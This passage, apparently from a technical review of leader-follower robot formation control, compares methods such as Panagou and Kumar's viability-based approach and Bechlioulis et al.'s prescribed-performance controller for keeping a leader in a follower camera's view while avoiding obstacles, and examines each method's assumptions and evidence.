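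The gap between two obstacles must be at least twice the sum of the robot's radius and its required clearance. A robot with a radius of 20 centimetres and a clearance of 5 centimetres would need a gap of half a metre. If the gaps are wide enough, the method works from almost every starting position, with exceptions such as an exactly head-on approach to an obstacle that stands in line with the goal heading. However, Panagou offered only preliminary ideas for polygonal obstacles, the kind in the article with Kumar, and the method does not have to protect a trailing robot.

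### More than two robots

When Panagou and Kumar extend the design to more than two robots, each follower still has one target to keep in view. In a chain, that target is the robot ahead, so every robot between the first and the last is both a follower and a leader.

This double role creates a problem that doesn't arise with only two robots. The first robot can choose gentle turns to help the robot behind it, but a robot in the middle has to make whatever turns keep its own leader in view, and the next robot has to handle them.

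Morbidi and colleagues had already extended their results from a pair to chains of n vehicles, but a chain can be demanding. Suppose a third vehicle with an identical visibility box follows the pair whose figures were given earlier. The middle vehicle has to vary its speed more than the first, so the conditions for a pair allow it to turn at only about 0.12 radians per second. To keep the first vehicle in view, it may need to turn at 0.38 radians per second, more than three times as fast. It will not always turn that hard, so the third vehicle could still keep up in practice, but applying the pair's guarantee to each link separately does not prove it.

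Panagou and Kumar's leader can reduce the problem by driving in a way that the whole chain can follow. *Coordination of Multiple Robotic Vehicles in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments* notes that the leader's turns have to widen as the number of robots grows, which suggests that it plans for the entire chain, as a tractor driver does when pulling several trailers.

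## What is guaranteed, and on what assumptions

Panagou and Kumar's task in 2012 and 2014 involves five claims: permanent visibility for a pair that starts in K, no collision between the robots, no collision with obstacles, convergence to a set of desired positions, and no exchange of information.

The claim about information describes the design, so it needs no proof. If K includes a minimum distance, the claim about visibility also rules out a collision between leader and follower. In a longer chain, though, such a minimum only keeps neighbours apart, so the first robot could still hit the third if the chain doubled back. The claim about obstacles depends on visibility and convergence, because the leader's plan relies on the follower being roughly in its place.

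Panagou and Kumar support their claims with mathematics and simulations. The condition at the edge of K comes from Nagumo's theorem. Sun, Greiff and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative constrained motion coordination of networked heterogeneous vehicles*, state the theorem for systems in which each starting state leads to exactly one motion. For such a system, a closed set is forward invariant if and only if the system's velocity lies in the contingent cone at every point on the set's edge. The guarantee therefore fails if even one point on the edge of K has no viable control.

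For a real pair of robots, the guarantee needs five premises:

- The pair starts inside K.
- The leader drives so that the follower always has a viable control.
- The obstacles are polygons, and the map of them is correct.
- The camera detects the leader whenever it is in the field of view.
- The robots carry out their commands exactly.

### The starting position and the leader's driving

Starting in K is usually easy to arrange, because someone can place the robots in view of one another. But in *Coordination of Multiple Robotic Vehicles in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments* (2021), Bechlioulis, Vlantis and Kyriakopoulos point out that a team can start so folded up that no motion both avoids collisions and preserves visibility. The robots would then have to change the order in which they follow one another.

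The assumption about the leader's driving is more demanding. Before designing any controller, Sun and colleagues ask whether a joint motion exists that respects each vehicle's limits and the constraints between the vehicles. Morbidi and colleagues answered this question for any leader that stays within the speed and turning limits they set. If the leader drives to suit its follower, the follower should not need to be as agile, but the guarantee then covers only leaders that drive this way. It would no longer apply if a person took over the leader's controls and turned sharply.

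Neither abstract describes a way for the leader to check on its follower. Suppose both robots are driving at half a metre per second, one metre apart, and the follower's wheels slip for a second, widening the gap to a metre and a half. A leader without a rear-facing sensor would carry on as planned. Another one-second slip before the follower caught up would put the leader at the limit of the follower's view if its camera had a 2-metre range.

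### The map and the widening turn

The restriction to polygons wastes very little floor space. For example, a round pillar with a radius of 50 centimetres fits inside an eight-sided polygon whose corners stick out only 4 centimetres beyond it, and the planner can use that polygon in place of the pillar.

The method also needs the map in advance, which is a bigger restriction. If someone leaves a box on the inside of a bend, the leader's plan won't account for it. The leader might have a sensor that lets it swerve, but the follower's rules concern only the leader, so it has no way to steer round the box.

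Bechlioulis and colleagues object that Panagou and Kumar's scheme works only in known polygonal environments and that the wide turns a long formation needs may not fit in a narrow space. They knew this line of work well, since one of them, Kyriakopoulos, had written several of the earlier papers on viability and dipolar fields with Panagou.

The trailer comparison shows how fast the leader's turning radius could grow with the number of robots. Suppose that n followers each keep the robot ahead in the centre of the picture at distance ρ, and that the leader drives round a circle of radius R. Applying Pythagoras once for each follower gives the last one a circle of radius √(R² − nρ²). If the strip between the first and last tracks may be at most w wide, the leader needs

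R ≥ (nρ² + w²) / 2w

With robots one metre apart and a strip half a metre wide, one follower requires a radius of 1.25 metres. Each additional follower adds a metre, so seven require 7.25 metres.

This calculation overstates the problem for a single corner, because the robots at the back settle into their smaller circles only if the turn lasts long enough. Closer spacing also helps considerably. Seven followers half a metre apart would need a radius of only 2 metres, although the leader's sideways motion would then shift its bearing twice as fast. The objection is still serious for long formations in buildings.

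Bechlioulis and colleagues say that Panagou and Kumar's scheme needs neither information exchange nor velocity measurements. Of the other schemes they review for spaces with obstacles, one requires a communication network and another requires global position measurements.

### A wall in the line of sight

Bechlioulis and colleagues define the leader as visible when it is inside the camera's sector and the straight line between the two robots does not cross an obstacle. The second condition covers cases like the corridor bend, where a wall hid the leader.

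It is unclear from the published descriptions whether Panagou and Kumar's guarantee includes the second condition. In the 2012 abstract, they define the set K by inequality constraints on the state, and they do not mention blocked lines of sight in either abstract. If K limits only distance and angle, a pair could remain in K while a wall blocks the follower's view of the leader.

In the tractor-trailer model, the imaginary bar between tractor and trailer lies along the line of sight. A planner could therefore keep the view clear by treating the bar as a solid part of the vehicle and keeping it away from the walls, as long as the follower stays close to its planned position. It is unclear whether the 2014 planner does this.

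*Connectivity Preserving Decentralized UAV Swarm Navigation* deals with blocked views directly. In this 2024 paper, Palani, Fukushima and Izuhara define a control barrier function as the distance from the line between two robots to the nearest obstacle point, minus a required clearance. Both robots adjust their motion to keep this function positive. They detect obstacles within a limited range, so only the leader needs a path in advance.

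Palani and colleagues instead assume that the robots are aircraft that can accelerate in any direction, and that each can sense the positions and velocities of neighbours all round it. A robot may drop its link to one neighbour if other links keep the group connected, whereas each of Panagou and Kumar's followers must keep its one target in view.

They simulated ten robots in tunnels of various widths, with 25 trials per width, and counted the time steps in which a robot broke a limit. In straight tunnels at least 30 centimetres wide, the version that solves an optimisation problem at every step had no violations, while an earlier method based on repulsive forces had them in 1.6% to 4.2% of time steps. In tunnels with corners, the robots sometimes failed to get through at widths of 30 centimetres or less. At 40 centimetres or more, the optimising version had violations in at most 0.005% of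 time steps.

These figures are good, but the limits are soft, as they can be in the quadrotor filter of Santjoko and colleagues. A robot can break a limit, and a recovery mode then brings it back within bounds. Palani and colleagues also flew five quadrotors through a 60-centimetre hole in a wall. The quadrotors broke their limits a few times but did not collide. A motion-capture system supplied their positions, so the flight did not test whether a camera could keep its target in view.

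### Followers that avoid walls themselves

Bechlioulis and colleagues give each follower a proximity sensor as well as a camera. The followers have no map and no radio, but they can detect nearby walls and steer away from them, so the leader does not need to predict every follower's track from a model.

Their controller keeps the distance error and the bearing between bounds that move over time. In one simulation, the bearing bounds start at 45 degrees to either side. In open space they close in towards 5.7 degrees, passing 20 degrees after one second and 7.7 degrees after three. If e is the error and e_low and e_high are its bounds, the follower's commands depend on

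ε = ln((e − e_low) / (e_high − e))

This quantity is zero midway between the bounds and, as with Panagou's Lyapunov-like barrier functions, grows without limit near either of them.

When the follower or its line of sight gets close to a wall on one side, the bearing bounds shift so that the line of sight swings away from the wall. When walls are close on both sides, swinging away from one would bring the line of sight closer to the other, so the follower moves closer to its leader instead.

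The follower does not need to measure the leader's speed, because its corrections eventually outweigh any motion the leader can make. The leader's speed only has to have some limit, but the proof also assumes that the follower can drive and turn as fast as the formula requires. Bechlioulis and colleagues leave limits on the follower's commands to future work, although a follower can easily need to move faster than its leader.

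Panagou and Kumar's theorem also assumes that the leader's path is feasible, meaning that every follower can track it safely while keeping its predecessor in view. Finding such a path is much of the leader's task. The proof shows that distance and bearing stay within their bounds. It does not separately derive that these bounds, as they shift, always keep the followers away from the walls. That depends on the feasible path and on how well the rule for shifting the bounds works.

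In simulation, a leader and seven followers drove through narrow passages with sharp corners without collisions or loss of view. The followers' speed commands oscillated, and their turning commands changed quickly, which could be hard on real motors. In another simulation, two followers with a view of only 23 degrees to either side got through a sharp-cornered corridor containing irregular obstacles. There was no test on physical robots.

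### Losing the leader and finding it again

Panagou and Kumar set out conditions under which the leader cannot be lost, so Bechlioulis and colleagues are a little unfair to them in complaining that earlier work ruled out this loss by assumption. Neither of Panagou and Kumar's abstracts includes a recovery plan for when those conditions fail, and the Athens controller has none either.

Wang and colleagues' 2019 scheme for unmapped obstacles allows the follower to lose sight of its leader. When that happens, the follower switches to another mode and drives to the leader's last observed position, relying on the leader being visible from there. According to Bechlioulis and colleagues, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the scheme in experiments but could not guarantee that the follower would regain sight of the leader.

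Suppose the follower is one metre from that position and both robots travel at half a metre per second. The follower arrives after two seconds, and by then the leader has driven another metre. The leader is probably visible again if the corridor is long and straight, but in a zigzag it may already have turned another corner.

Bechlioulis and colleagues simulated Wang and colleagues' method in their sharp-cornered corridor. The follower lost the leader at the first sharp corner and could not see it from the place where it had last been in view. In a separate comparison with two followers, Wang and colleagues' method repeatedly exceeded the camera's angle limits, while the Athens controller stayed within them. Bechlioulis and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, used a different simulator for each method, and scored a temporary loss as a failure even though Wang and colleagues had designed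 their method to handle such losses.

### When the camera misses the leader

K describes only where the leader is, so being in K does not guarantee that the follower's software recognises the leader. Glare could hide a leader one metre straight ahead. The pair would still be in K, but the follower would have no current measurement for calculating its commands. A false detection could be worse, because the follower might keep a similar-looking object in the centre of the picture while the leader drove away.

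*Formation Tracking of Mobile Robots Using Only Constrained and Faulty Visual Feedback* (2025) addresses both problems for wheeled robots with a colour-and-depth camera and no communication. The faults include blocked views, changes in lighting, failed depth images and false detections of similar objects. The follower diagnoses the type of fault and resumes tracking in a way that depends on it. The method does not need the leader's velocity, and the evidence includes simulations and real-world experiments.

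Continuous tracking is guaranteed only while there are no visual faults. During a fault, the follower depends on diagnosing the fault correctly and being able to pick up the leader again. This guarantee is weaker than permanent visibility, but it covers events that a proof about K leaves out.

### Commands and real wheels

A proof based on the unicycle model assumes that a robot's speed and turning rate change instantly on command. Suppose a leader one metre ahead starts crossing to the left at half a metre per second, and a stationary follower takes a tenth of a second to respond. The leader's bearing changes by 2.9 degrees in that time, so a leader already at the left edge of the follower's view moves out of sight.

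Designers can allow for such errors by making K smaller than the camera's real field of view. With a camera that sees 30 degrees to either side, a limit of 27 degrees would roughly cover this delay. Palani and colleagues use margins of this kind in their simulations, where the robots try to stay 10 centimetres from obstacles, although a collision in the model occurs only at zero distance.

Liu, Ge and Goh (2019) come closest to a physical test of Panagou and Kumar's approach in *Vision-Based Leader-Follower Formation Control of Multiagents With Visibility Constraints*. They also use a dipolar vector field to form and hold the formation, without communication. Each robot's only sensor is a Kinect depth camera, which estimates the relative position and heading of the robot ahead. Liu and colleagues convert the Kinect's limits into limits on the follower's commands, then use an auxiliary system,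 a set of extra variables alongside the robot's own, to account for how those limits affect the formation.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in a robot simulator and on Turtlebot2s, which are small wheeled research robots. The physical follower had to work with real camera measurements and motors, which Panagou and Kumar's simulations could not test. However, Liu and colleagues' abstract does not list obstacle avoidance as an aim, so the experiments give little evidence about the corner problem.
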